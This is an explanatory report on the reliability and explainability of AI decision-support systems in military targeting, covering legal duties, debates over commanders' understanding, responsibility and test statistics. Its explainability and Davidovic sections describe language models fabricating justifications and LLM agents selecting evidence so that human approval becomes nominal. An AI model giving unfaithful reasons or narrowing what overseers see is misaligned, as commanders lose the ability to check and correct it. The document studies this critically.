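# Reliability and explainability of AI decision support in military operations

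## What decision-support systems do, and what reliability and explainability mean

Armed forces use decision-support systems to sort intelligence, identify possible targets, estimate the effects of weapons and propose courses of action. An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is machine-learning software that informs or recommends a military decision that a human formally takes. Decision support is one of the most widespread military applications of AI, according to *AI in Military Decision Making*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) announcement of an expert dialogue. Reports on the American Maven Smart System and on Israel's Lavender and Gospel have drawn public attention to these systems, but *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) observes that most of the debate still concerns autonomous weapons. States discuss decision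 support at the United Nations and at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. Much of the discussion concerns how far a commander can rely on a system's advice and how useful an explanation of that advice is.

### One nomination, from sensor to approval

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account that the conflict-monitoring group made with the AI Now Institute, follows an invented and simplified attack in a war between two neighbours. One army's algorithms scan satellite images of an enemy town for changes and flag twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. This filtering narrows the analysts' search from the whole town to twelve places. The army then draws a virtual fence round the building and logs every phone that crosses it.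 Software intercepts and translates a text from one of the phones. The translation is an estimate, but it appears on the screen as plain text. The analyst on shift does not speak the dialect, the duty translator is away, and the words "launching soon" trigger an emergency protocol.

The system then matches the SIM card to its registered owner, a man of thirty called Christo, and looks up his risk score. Every resident has a score from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of belonging to the opposing army. The system classifies anyone at seven or above as a member, and Christo scores seven. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence: social-media posts (again in machine translation), a contact list showing that about 30 per cent of his Facebook connections belong to the opposing army, six phone calls to its members, and three camera sightings near one of its bases. The analyst skips part of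 this and confirms the score. Command signs off quickly and sends a surveillance drone. The drone's software labels four figures as military-aged males, based on their size and gait, and labels the objects they are loading as large boxes or crates. The commander then receives an urgent recommendation to strike before the trucks leave, and approves or refuses it.

In this story the analyst draws the final conclusion, but some designs leave that to the software. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel with observations by the organisation, gives the example of an output that shows "85% confidence" that a vehicle is a threatening enemy tank and then names long-range artillery as the best course of action.

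Airwars wrote its story as a warning and arranged the failures to suit, so it can't be used to estimate how often any step goes wrong. It does show how the steps depend on one another. A poor translation triggers the protocol, which shortens the review to three minutes, and the review relies on more translations. Holland Michel worries about the same process in the ICRC report: when one system combines several analyses into a single output, where people used to take part at each step, the person at the end has little left to decide except whether to trust the system.

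### The targeting cycle, and where autonomous weapons differ

National doctrines divide targeting in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condense them into four phases. First, commanders set the goals. Staff then identify and list targets and match each one with a means of attack. The third phase is execution, in which forces find and strike the target. The fourth is assessment of the damage. In practice, the phases overlap, and the process can return to an earlier phase.

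AI-DSS can appear in all four phases, though Blanchard and Bruun think their use in setting goals is still mostly an aspiration. In the second phase, the software nominates and ranks targets, or estimates harm to civilians and their property. During execution, it can track a target or show which weapon is available, and afterwards it can compare images to assess what the strike destroyed. Christo's score belongs to the second phase and the drone's labels to the third. Across the phases, a decision-support system may describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend what to do, and many do more than one of these.

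Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It works only in the execution phase and need not contain AI; some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. People decide beforehand what kinds of target it will attack, and the weapon applies that decision to particular objects. With an AI-DSS, a person makes each particular decision. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a soldier, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by an AI-DSS kills nobody unless a person believes it and acts on it.

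That person is therefore the safeguard, and the distinction depends on how much part they take in the decision. The same American Patriot air-defence system can run in a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, or in an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target itself. Blanchard and Bruun add that an AI-DSS can in effect become an autonomous weapon when its operator merely passes recommendations on, and that a direct link from the software to a weapon, or a procedure built for speed, makes this more likely. For a similar reason, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, use the word "support" with reservations. The word implies that the software strengthens human judgement, but in some of the cases they review, the software appears to weaken it.

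### Rules, learned models and language models

Decision-support systems date from the 1970s. The early ones relied on intricate decision trees, with rules written by programmers. A standard example is a tool that uses an aircraft's fuel and speed to calculate how far it can fly. The same inputs always give the same answer, and a navigator who doubts the answer can redo the calculation by hand. But somebody has to think of every rule, and the large rule-based systems of the 1980s became impossible to maintain as the number of rules grew.

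Machine learning uses examples in place of written rules. Developers show a model many images labelled "missile", and it later classifies a new object by its resemblance to them. Because nobody wrote the criterion, users cannot simply look it up. The ICRC report also describes such models as probabilistic and warns that they may give different outputs for the same input. This is often true of large language models, which learn from great quantities of text to produce likely continuations of it. A finished image classifier, left unchanged, normally gives the same output for an identical picture, but its users cannot foresee how it will classify a picture unlike those it learned from. Militaries use language models, or suppliers offer them, for translating intercepts, drafting briefings and answering questions about a file. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a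 chatbot for choosing the munition to destroy a given target.

With so much under one label, a general verdict on "military AI" has little content. This is the argument of Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, who want participants in the debate to name the system and its task each time. They compare three products that all process intelligence. Clearview AI's face recognition raises the question of false matches and of bias by appearance. Primer's tool for intercepted speech has next to no such problem, but may take a harmless local idiom for something suspect. Palantir's MetaConstellation merges satellite, radar and text data, so it inherits the weaknesses of every model inside it, and its question-and-answer interface may encourage users to accept what they read. A flaw in one of the three is no evidence against the others. (Much of what is public about all three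 comes from the companies' own marketing.)

Wood and colleagues also separate the processing of intelligence from the nomination of targets. They concede that both kinds of system can make the same mistake, but an analyst can weigh a mistaken report against other reports, whereas a mistaken nomination is already a proposal to kill someone. Their advice is sound, but a precise name does not determine how a system behaves in use, as the two modes of the Patriot show. Wood and colleagues leave context aside for lack of space, though they grant that it usually matters more than the system. Anyone making a claim about reliability therefore has to specify the software, the task and the setting.

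### Reliability, accuracy, robustness and calibration

Reliability is the rate at which a system performs as required, under stated conditions and over a stated period. This wording is close to that of ISO/IEC TS 5723, the international standard that Blanchard and Bruun follow. Because the definition includes the conditions, if a vehicle detector meets its requirement on nine flights in ten during a month of clear-weather trials, its reliability is known for clear weather but still unknown for fog.

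Accuracy is narrower than reliability. It is the share of outputs that are correct on a particular set of cases. A translation tool that renders 95 of 100 test messages correctly is 95 per cent accurate on those messages. A commander may learn little from this figure, as two hypothetical examples show. In the first, a target nomination passes through five automated steps, each right 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, all five steps will be right in only 77 per cent of cases. In the second, a scoring tool assesses 10,000 phone owners in a town, 100 of whom are fighters. It correctly classifies 95 per cent of the fighters and 95 per cent of the civilians. It therefore flags 95 fighters and 495 civilians, so fewer than one in six of the people it flags are fighters, even though the tool is 95 per cent accurate.

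Robustness is how well performance holds when conditions change or an adversary interferes. A robust tank recogniser trained on desert images would still work in a snowy forest, or when the enemy hangs netting over the tanks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025) that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. In war, adversaries deliberately create such settings by deceiving and changing their habits, so training data can quickly go out of date, as the ICRC points out.

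Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system identifies a hundred vehicles as tanks with 85 per cent confidence, about 85 of them are tanks, but the gunner cannot tell from the figure which ones. It is also not always clear what the figure covers. In the ICRC's example, one percentage precedes a claim about the type of vehicle, a claim about the threat it poses and a recommendation to use artillery. Testers can compare the vehicle type with the facts. The threat is harder to check, and for the "best course of action" they have no correct answer to compare the recommendation with.

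CSET makes a related distinction between predictions based on physical laws, such as the flight of a shell, and predictions about people, such as the enemy's next move. There are no accurate models for predicting the enemy's next move, the data are scarce and partly deceptive, and some uncertainty will remain however good the software becomes. A system's success at predicting the flight of shells is therefore no reason to trust its predictions of enemy intentions.

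### Explainability and the terms around it

Explainability is the ability to give a particular person usable reasons for a particular output. For example, the system might show the analyst that the six phone calls, not the posts, raised Christo's score from six to seven. People often use three other terms for explainability, but these have different meanings.

A model is interpretable if a person can see from its structure how inputs lead to an output, as with the fuel calculation. Transparency means disclosing information about the system, as when a supplier tells a brigade which dialects its translation tool learned from and how it performed in tests. Traceability means keeping records that let someone reconstruct a decision and its inputs afterwards, such as a log of the scoring model's version, the text message in the original language and the items the analyst opened in those three minutes.

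An army can have one of these properties without the others. It may have all of a system's code and still find the system opaque, meaning that users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. It may log every step of a strike and still be unable to explain the score behind it. In the Airwars story, the software lists the evidence that went into Christo's rating but not how much each item counted, so the analyst cannot tell from the list whether one mistranslated post made the difference. Someone would have to remove the post and recalculate the score to find out.

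When a model is not interpretable, the explanation has to come from a separate method or from a language model that writes one. It then matters whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what produced the output. An explanation can be clear, convincing and helpful in tone without being faithful.

### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, places three duties on those who plan and carry out attacks.

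The principle of distinction requires attackers to target only military objectives, fighters, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. When there is doubt about a person, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the attacker to treat that person as a civilian. A score for resemblance to known fighters is at most evidence that someone is a fighter, and having fighters among their Facebook connections does not make them a lawful target.

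Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. The attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the direct military gain, and must not attack if the harm would be excessive. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but deciding whether their deaths would be excessive is a value judgement, which in the ICRC's view a person must make and answer for.

Precautions in attack include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, an article on AI-DSS and proportionality, stresses that these steps and the general duty of constant care apply before and during the weighing of civilian harm against military gain. A commander cannot skip them because the attack looks proportionate.

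Decision support can help planners assess information from all available sources, as the law expects, because software searches more of them than a staff can. The ICRC accepts this but holds that a single system's output alone is unlikely to be enough for a legal assessment. It also objects to speed for its own sake, because slowing down, which soldiers call tactical patience, is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. Holland Michel cites a study in which a planning tool cut a 16-hour process to 20 minutes. Whether civilians benefit from such savings depends on how the staff use the time.

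Article 36 of the same protocol obliges states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Such a review is an assurance measure, meaning a contractual, technical or legal step intended to justify confidence in a system. In its 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC calls legal reviews a key mechanism for compliance as AI enters military decision-making. Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear how far the obligation extends to an AI-DSS, which informs an attack but is not a weapon.

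### Who needs which explanation

Explainability is always for somebody, and the people around a strike want to know different things at different moments.

| Person | When | What the explanation has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Operator or analyst | In the minutes before passing advice on | Whether this output may be wrong, and what to check it against |
| Commander | Before admitting the system to an operation, and again at approval | Where the system works and where it fails; which parts of the advice are observation and which are estimate |
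| Legal adviser | At the legal review, and during planning | Whether lawful use is possible; which facts support the target's status and the estimate of civilian harm |
| Developer | During testing, and after an error | Which data or which part of the model caused the error, and whether a repair causes new ones |
| Investigator | Weeks or years later | Which version produced which output, who saw it, and who approved the strike |

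The ICRC asks that operators and commanders be able to understand an output and challenge it, with another source to compare it with and enough time to think. A developer's chart of a model's internal weights would not help an analyst who has three minutes and needs a one-line reason. Developers would learn little from that reason because they need to see many errors, so CSET recommends that units share performance figures with data scientists and testers.

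Investigators are in the weakest position because they depend on what others chose to record. Blanchard and Bruun describe two obstacles they face, the opacity of the software and the number of people, from designers to users, whose choices contributed to an output. A third is that some systems can keep updating while in use, so an investigator who reruns Christo's data a year later may get a five. Without a record of the model as it was when it produced the seven, nobody can tell whether that score was justified.

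Even if all five people had what they need, two difficulties would remain, and most of the evidence on AI-DSS concerns one or the other. The first arises when advice is usually right but the user cannot check it. Suppose the translation tool used by the analyst in the Airwars story has an excellent record. The analyst can learn from that record how often the tool errs, but not whether it has mistranslated this message, and the only person who could tell is off duty. Some users in that position fall into automation bias, accepting machine advice too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. Others show algorithm aversion and reject advice because it comes from a machine, even when it is right. Neither group can find out at that moment whether it has made a mistake.

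The other difficulty is that a system may give reasons for its advice that are not the real ones. CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications and can make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. Suppose a model summarises Christo's file and reports that his three trips past the base decided his score, when the score came almost entirely from his phone contacts. The analyst checks the camera footage, finds that he did make the trips, and approves. But nobody has checked the calls, which may have been to his brother.

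## Arguments over whether a commander must understand the system's advice

The commander in the Airwars story approves or refuses a strike on advice that nobody in the headquarters can fully check. Writers on military AI disagree about whether anyone may use such advice. Some think a commander must understand why the system gave it. Others would accept a proven record or long familiarity with the system instead. More pessimistic writers think the commander's understanding hardly matters, because the software has already settled the outcome by choosing what the commander sees.

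People in this debate use "understand" to mean knowing how a model computes its output, knowing what evidence the output rests on, or knowing only what the output measures and when it tends to be wrong. Hardly anyone asks commanders to follow the computation, and the dispute is mostly about whether they must know the evidence.

### Understanding as a condition of attack

Those who say a commander must understand the system's advice start from the legal duties to verify a target and to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. They argue that a commander has to examine the grounds for a nomination to verify it, and an opaque system provides none. Weighing the harm is also difficult, because an estimate of four civilian deaths is of little use to a commander who does not know whether it counts the people in the basement. On this view, a commander who cannot say why the system nominated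 an object may not attack it on that advice.

*Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) records a session at the 2023 REAIM summit in which speakers came close to this position. Jurriaan van Diggelen of the Dutch research organisation TNO argued that users who cannot explain how a system reached a decision are not properly engaged and may follow it blindly. Neil Davison of the ICRC added that an algorithm's output is only a technical proxy for a legal judgement. Software can detect that a man is carrying a rifle, but whether a soldier may lawfully shoot him at that moment depends on the man's behaviour and on who is nearby. Davison also said that a system can learn an unlawful practice, such as targeting men of a certain age who carry weapons in a certain area. The system could apply that criterion consistently, and a commander who saw only the targets it nominated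 might never notice the criterion was unlawful.

The weak step in the argument is the inference that a commander who must verify a target must also examine the system's reasons for nominating it. A commander can verify a nomination without knowing those reasons, for instance by sending a second drone to see whether the tank is there. This works well for tanks but badly for the claim that a man belongs to an armed group, because a camera can't show membership and the software may have already used all the available evidence. So the case for requiring reasons is strong for inferences about people and much weaker for objects that somebody can go and look at.

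Explanations also take time to read. Van Diggelen warned that users may get more information than they can consider, and he wanted explanations to be brief. But a brief explanation leaves things out, and it may not reflect how the system actually reached its advice. A rule that commanders may not act without an explanation would give suppliers a motive to provide one whether or not it was true.

### Proven reliability instead of understanding

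Lauri Vasankari, a former Finnish naval officer, makes the opposite case in *War Machine Learning* (2026), arguing that armed forces adopt these systems because they expect them to outperform people. Bias, emotion and fatigue distort human judgement, yet the public treats widespread human error as normal while it scrutinises every accident with an autonomous machine. If a system measurably outperforms people, refusing it for lack of an explanation means accepting more mistakes, some of which kill civilians. On this view, armed forces should judge the system by its results.

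Vasankari thinks the usual demand for human oversight puts the operator in an impossible position. A force will deploy a system only if it seems exceptionally reliable, but operators seldom question such a system. An operator who distrusts it too much cancels its advantage, while one who trusts it too readily becomes what he calls a "surrogate scapegoat" for its errors. He proposes that operators support the system instead of overseeing it, by asking whether they have information the system lacks, such as that a market reopened yesterday, after the last satellite pass.

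Suppose a system makes 1,000 nominations, of which 50 are wrong. An operator who rejects 100 at random will remove about 5 wrong ones and 95 right ones. An operator who rejects only the 30 nominations around the reopened market might remove 20 wrong ones. Even so, Vasankari treats accepting a wrong nomination and rejecting a right one as equal errors when worrying about excessive distrust. The law gives more weight to the first, because it resolves doubt about a person in favour of civilian status. Rejecting at random still prevents about five mistaken attacks, and somebody has to decide whether preventing them is worth missing about 95 targets.

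A more accurate system may not save civilians if it also leads to more attacks. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) report in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that proponents say such systems promise more accurate operations and better compliance with IHL. If an unaided staff attacks 100 targets and gets 10 wrong, while a staff with the software gets only 5 in 100 wrong but finds and attacks 300, mistaken attacks rise from 10 to 15. Civilians may die because a commander refuses the more accurate system or because a commander adopts it. Klaudia Klonowska, an international lawyer at the REAIM session, asked whether people are comparing a system's accuracy with that of a human with a gun or with something else.

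A record of reliability also goes out of date. According to Vasankari's own chapter on testing, an update to a model invalidates earlier assurance or at least calls for new tests. The force has therefore proved the reliability of only one version, under the conditions of the tests. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which takes an autonomous ground vehicle as its example, allows for this by having the commander build up "functional confidence" in a system and delegate to it only within defined bounds. That makes the claim more modest and easier to defend, but someone must still notice when the operation has moved outside the bounds, and an enemy who has found a way to deceive the system will try to hide it. Gregor Pavlin of the defence company Thales told the REAIM session that engineers are trying to build in warnings for when a system may have become less reliable.

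The argument from proven reliability cannot support advice whose correctness nobody can check. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) contrasts cryptography with AI advice on whether to go to war. An army knows what it wants from a cipher, and it can discover that the cipher has failed when the enemy reads a message and acts on it. But if leaders launch a pre-emptive strike because software classified troop movements as preparation for an attack, nobody can find out whether the attack would have come. Many courses of action recommended during a war have the same problem.

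Finally, a system can be reliable at the wrong thing. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, imagines one that unfailingly finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but never takes account of civilians nearby. A second system that holds back more often would hit fewer targets but comply better with the law. Wood considers it a badly formed question to ask which system is more trustworthy without naming the mission.

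### Whether human reasons are easier to see

Defenders of opaque systems often reply that commanders already take advice from people whose reasoning they cannot inspect. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* reviews evidence that much human decision-making also has transparency problems, and raises the concern that critics hold automated systems to an unrealistically high standard. People often do not know why they reached a decision and supply respectable reasons afterwards. An intelligence officer who says that six phone calls convinced her about a man may really have reacted to his photograph. Peters (2024) makes a related point about science in *Living with Uncertainty*. Researchers who generalise from evidence always risk being wrong, with or without AI, so he thinks that some uncertainty about what produced an AI's output need not rule out trusting it.

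Peters also gives the best answer to this comparison. In *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons* (2024), he observes that people who give reasons for a decision often then regulate themselves to think and act in line with those reasons. The officer who cited the phone calls has committed herself to that reason, so her colleagues will expect her to withdraw the nomination if the calls turn out to have been to the man's brother, and to treat the next man with similar calls the same way. Even if her reason poorly describes what she was thinking, it may still be a fair guide to what she will do later. Software that generates an explanation does not adjust its later outputs to fit it, so a user who reads the explanation as if a colleague had given it may expect consistency that the software lacks.

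Peters claims only that people frequently regulate themselves in this way, and how well tired officers do it in wartime is an open question. But a commander can also ask a human adviser what would change his mind, notice that he has not slept, or send him to look again. Van Diggelen compared an AI system to a new employee, who earns more freedom with each assignment done well. The comparison is useful, but it assumes that past assignments are a good guide to the next one. With people they usually are, because we know roughly how a competent person's skill carries over from one job to another. We know much less about how a model's performance carries over, which partly justifies the double standard of asking for more evidence from the machine.

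### Familiarity, dogs and handlers

Wood accepts that many systems will stay opaque and would base trust in them on familiarity rather than explanation. He argues that people trust one another without seeing inside one another's heads, and that soldiers trust working dogs in the same way. A handler who has worked with a dog for long enough senses when it is about to misbehave. Wood compares opaque AI systems to dogs because people can train them to do a task reliably, yet they may still act unpredictably and against their users' wishes. He concludes that the people in charge of these systems should become handlers rather than think of themselves as users.

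The handlers would join the project long before deployment. They would learn what data the system trains on, watch the mistakes it makes and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether using the system is lawful in each situation, and would halt a strike if it is not. Afterwards, they would help the technicians with repairs and have a say in retraining. An army could not simply buy a finished system, just as it can't buy a trained dog and expect the dog to obey a stranger. Wood gives explanations a smaller role, arguing that they may help a handler who already knows the system but may also create a false sense of security and dull the handler's instincts.

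Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, set out when a commander should use an opaque system. Their default is not to deploy it. They treat judgement as a limited resource that stress and fatigue deplete and rest restores. They imagine a commander who can manage the present threat but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. If she has no spare subordinates and no predictable software that would relieve her enough, she may hand some tasks to an opaque system, such as sorting surveillance data or intercepting missiles. If she delegates and still has plenty of judgement left at the end of the day, she delegated too early. They intend this rule partly to prevent the loss of skills by keeping the use of such systems from becoming routine.

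Familiarity is useful, but it loses value when the system changes. A dog stays much the same from day to day, but a supplier can replace a model overnight, and the handler's sense of when it goes wrong then applies to the old version. Wood and Rebera themselves note that developers may retrain models within months or weeks, too fast for a full review. Wood's proposal to involve handlers in retraining would help, but only if the force delays updates until the handlers have relearned the system.

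An enemy who adapts creates a similar problem. Wood lists where his comparison fails: electronic warfare can confuse an AI system, an adversary can poison its training data, and a fault in one networked system can spread to many platforms at once. A handler can usually see that a dog is frightened, but a deceived classifier may display the same box and percentage as before, giving the handler no cue. Wood concedes that novel environments will always be difficult for these systems and wants handlers to keep this in mind. That is a good reason for caution in unfamiliar environments, but it does not help handlers who are unaware that the environment has changed.

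It is also unclear whether familiarity produces knowledge or only confidence. Wood remarks that pet owners may trust their animals far more than an animal psychologist would, but he admits in a footnote that owners do not always predict the animals' behaviour as well as the psychologist does. Intuition improves when people learn quickly whether they were right. A handler whose dog signals a buried mine learns within the hour whether the dog was correct, whereas an analyst who approves a target nomination may never learn whether the man killed was a fighter. Attachment can also distort judgement. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

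The handler model suits decision support less well than it suits robots. One person can live with one robot, but a targeting suite may serve several headquarters and draw on models from different suppliers, and few of its users will have seen any of those models during their own training. Wood and Rebera's rule also has a timing problem. The commander delegates because she expects to run short of judgement, but she needs judgement to supervise the system. The rule works only if she delegates early and keeps some judgement in reserve, which is hard to reconcile with ending the day with almost none left.

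### When software selects the evidence

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, thinks the commander's decision may come too late to matter. The paper is about agents built on language models, which take a goal in plain language, divide it into steps, use sensors and databases to carry them out, and repeat the process until they meet the goal. In one example, a commander believes that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks which. The agent finds that three cameras picked up a little blue, the colour of the hostage's clothes, and gives a probable answer. Along the way it can send out another sensor, decide what level of confidence is enough and choose when to consult a person. It may also raise its estimate of a threat because it has stored a similar pattern that preceded an earlier ambush,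 and the operator may not know this.

Davidovic thinks everyone who calls for human judgement should accept that this judgement, whatever its form, must be one of the main explanations for the outcome. Why forces hit one target rather than another depends largely on how the data is combined and analysed. If AI agents do this work, the main explanation lies with them. She concludes that using agents to combine intelligence in lethal operations is incompatible with the human judgement that international proposals demand.

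Davidovic holds this view even when a human gives the final approval. She describes a police officer who tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the murder weapon. The officer doesn't mention that video footage supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor files the charge, and months later the defendant turns out to be innocent. We would explain the mistake by what the officer left out, even though the prosecutor signed the papers. Davidovic argues that a commander who reasons over evidence that an agent has selected similarly does not exercise judgement in any substantive sense.

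She considers two other points where human judgement might enter. Developers and testers exercise it before deployment, but the agent reworks its goals as the situation changes, so their intentions no longer explain what it does. Supervisors could watch the agent live, but no person could follow so many steps, and any software that followed them for the supervisor would also have to interpret them. Others reach similar conclusions about decision support in general. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the American policy institute IAPS, warns that these systems structure the decision before a human is involved. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that people can keep formal authority over force while time pressure, cognitive limits and opacity reduce them to a marginal role.

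The prosecutor example is persuasive largely because the alibi was suppressed. Commanders have always worked from information selected by analysts, and nobody concludes that the commanders' own judgement was empty. Davidovic could reply that when the analysts are human, somebody's judgement still explains the outcome. Her objection would then be to replacing the analysts, and giving the commander a better understanding of the system would not answer it.

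The explanation for an outcome also depends on the question asked. The agent's selection may explain why the army struck one house rather than the one next door, while the commander's decision explains why it struck that night, with children at home. A commander's decisions explain much of what her forces do if she refuses a third of all nominations for her own reasons, but very little if she refuses one in a thousand. Davidovic's test could therefore give different results for two headquarters with the same software.

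This reply does not solve the problem of omitted evidence, because a commander can refuse a nomination only on the basis of what she knows. A prosecutor can ask for the rest of the file, and a commander could likewise order the agent to show any evidence against a nomination. But the agent would select that evidence, unless someone had the time and access to search the original feeds.

Davidovic limits her claim to certain agents, and she thinks human engagement can still reduce the risks of other systems, such as object-recognition software. She uses Lattice, a battle-management product from the American company Anduril, as her model, but acknowledges that no public evidence shows a language-model agent at its core. She rejects a ban as unrealistic. Where human judgement has no real effect, she calls final approval window-dressing and wants governments to stop treating it as a safeguard.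 She wants them to focus instead on testing, limits that no language model interprets, and rules for how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome.

### Who answers when reliable advice is wrong

Suppose a commander uses a system whose target nominations were right 98 times in 100 during trials. Conditions match the trials and she makes every required check, but the nomination is wrong and the strike kills a family. An article on algorithmic targeting in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, holds that the law's "reasonable commander" test still applies: whether a reasonable commander could have made the same decision on the information available at the time. This commander has probably committed no crime, just as if she had relied on a trusted scout who made an honest mistake.

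Investigators could at least ask whether the scout had been careless, but many people are involved in the software. Müller and colleagues divide them into developers, users and the integrators who fit a system into an existing organisation. They think integrators get too little attention, and give the example of the Signal chat in which American officials discussed a coming operation in Yemen. The encryption worked, but one official accidentally added a journalist because a phone had stored the wrong number for a contact. An AI-DSS can fail in the same way if the model is sound but nobody made sure that the analyst's screen would show a warning that a translation was an estimate.

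Wood would make the handler answer for what the system does, because it is the handler's job to decide when to remove its restraints. Wood and Rebera add that when a machine takes over part of a role, responsibility may move to other people but never disappears. Holding the handler responsible gives an inquiry someone to question, but blaming the handler is fair only if the handler could have foreseen or prevented the error. A handler who must answer for a model that someone else retrained the night before is close to being the scapegoat Vasankari describes.

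The commander may have to account for what she did, and her government may pay compensation, even if neither she nor anyone else is guilty of a crime. Responsibility for accepting two errors in a hundred is a separate question. Klonowska asked at the REAIM session whether false positives are the same as collateral damage. In a single attack they differ, because a commander who weighs collateral damage expects that civilians may die, while one who acts on a false positive believes she is attacking a lawful target. Over 1,000 nominations, however, about 20 errors are as predictable as collateral damage, and the officials who approved the system at that rate could have predicted them. Those officials should answer for the rate. If conditions no longer matched those of the trials, the people who kept the system in service should answer for that, and if the commander skipped her checks, she should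 answer for skipping them.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Much of the dispute turns on facts that someone could collect.

| Disputed claim | Facts needed |
|---|---|
| Commanders need the system's reasons in order to verify a target | Whether users who see reasons reject more wrong nominations without rejecting as many right ones, compared with users who have only a second source |
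| A proven record is enough | Error rates for the system and for an unaided staff on the same cases, and how the system's rate changes after an update or an enemy countermeasure |
| Refusing an accurate system costs civilian lives | Total civilian deaths with and without the system, including any change in the number of attacks |
| Handlers know when a system will fail | Whether they predict its failures better than newcomers who have a written list of its weaknesses, and how long they need to recover that skill after an update |
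| Human reasons guide later conduct | Whether officers' later nominations follow the reasons they gave for earlier ones |
| Final approval is window-dressing | How often approvers refuse, whether they refuse the wrong nominations, and whether they can find evidence the system left out |

Even a fair comparison would leave some disagreements unresolved. If it showed that an opaque system led to 40 civilian deaths where an unaided staff would have caused 60, Vasankari's argument would imply that the army should adopt the system. Davidovic notes that people who insist on human judgement do so for different reasons, including safety, responsibility and human dignity. Those who care only about safety should then agree with Vasankari. Those who believe that nobody should die on grounds that no human has judged can still reject the system, but they have to defend the 20 additional deaths.

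A test can count the civilians whom a cautious threshold spares and the fighters it misses, some of whom will go on to kill soldiers or other civilians. How many missed fighters an army should accept to spare one civilian is a moral question that these counts would not settle. A developer who sets the threshold without consulting anyone makes that moral decision alone.

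## Tests of reliability

Testers measure reliability by deciding what a system must do and in which conditions, running it on cases whose right answers they know, and counting how often it succeeds. Software that looks for targets can fail in two ways, so it needs two figures. Its detection rate is the share of real military objectives that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of all other objects that it flags. Even if a supplier reports both figures honestly, a commander may still badly misjudge how many alerts to believe, as with the tool that scored phone owners.

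### How many alerts are right

Suppose a detector scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military objectives. It flags 90 per cent of the objectives and 5 per cent of everything else. The staff receive 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of the alerts are right. Now suppose that most of the enemy force withdraws, leaving 10 objectives. The detector works as well as before, but it produces 9 correct alerts and about 500 false ones, so only about 2 per cent are right.

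The general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate, meaning the share of scanned objects that are objectives. Testers can measure d and f before a war. The base rate varies by place and day, and nobody knows it exactly because the detector is being used to find out which objects are objectives.

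The formula also gives the false-alarm rate a force would need for half its alerts to be right. With 100 objectives among 10,000 objects, the rate has to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. With 10 objectives, it has to fall to about 0.09 per cent. A second sensor can provide much of this improvement. If it has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first and examines the 585 alerts, it will confirm 81 of the correct ones and about 25 of the false ones, so roughly three in four of the remaining alerts will be right. This works only if the two sensors make unrelated mistakes. If both mistake a certain kind of school bus for a missile launcher, the second will confirm the first one's error.

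How bad a 15 per cent result is depends on how the staff use the alerts. The detector can help them search, since it has reduced the number of objects to check from 10,000 to 585, although it missed 10 objectives. Most of the 585 alerts would be wrong if the staff treated them as a list of targets.

### How many trials a claim needs

Rare failures are harder to measure than common ones because a short test may contain none. Suppose a system completes 200 trials without a failure. Its failure rate might be zero, but it might also be 1 in 100, since a system with that rate would pass all 200 trials about 13 per cent of the time.

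If p is the chance of failure in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually set the upper bound on p at the value that would produce such a run only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 200 failure-free trials, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1.5 per cent. Claiming a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failure-free trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 4,700 trials to make the same claim.

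Browne and Bailey write in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, whereas a physical system might need few test conditions.

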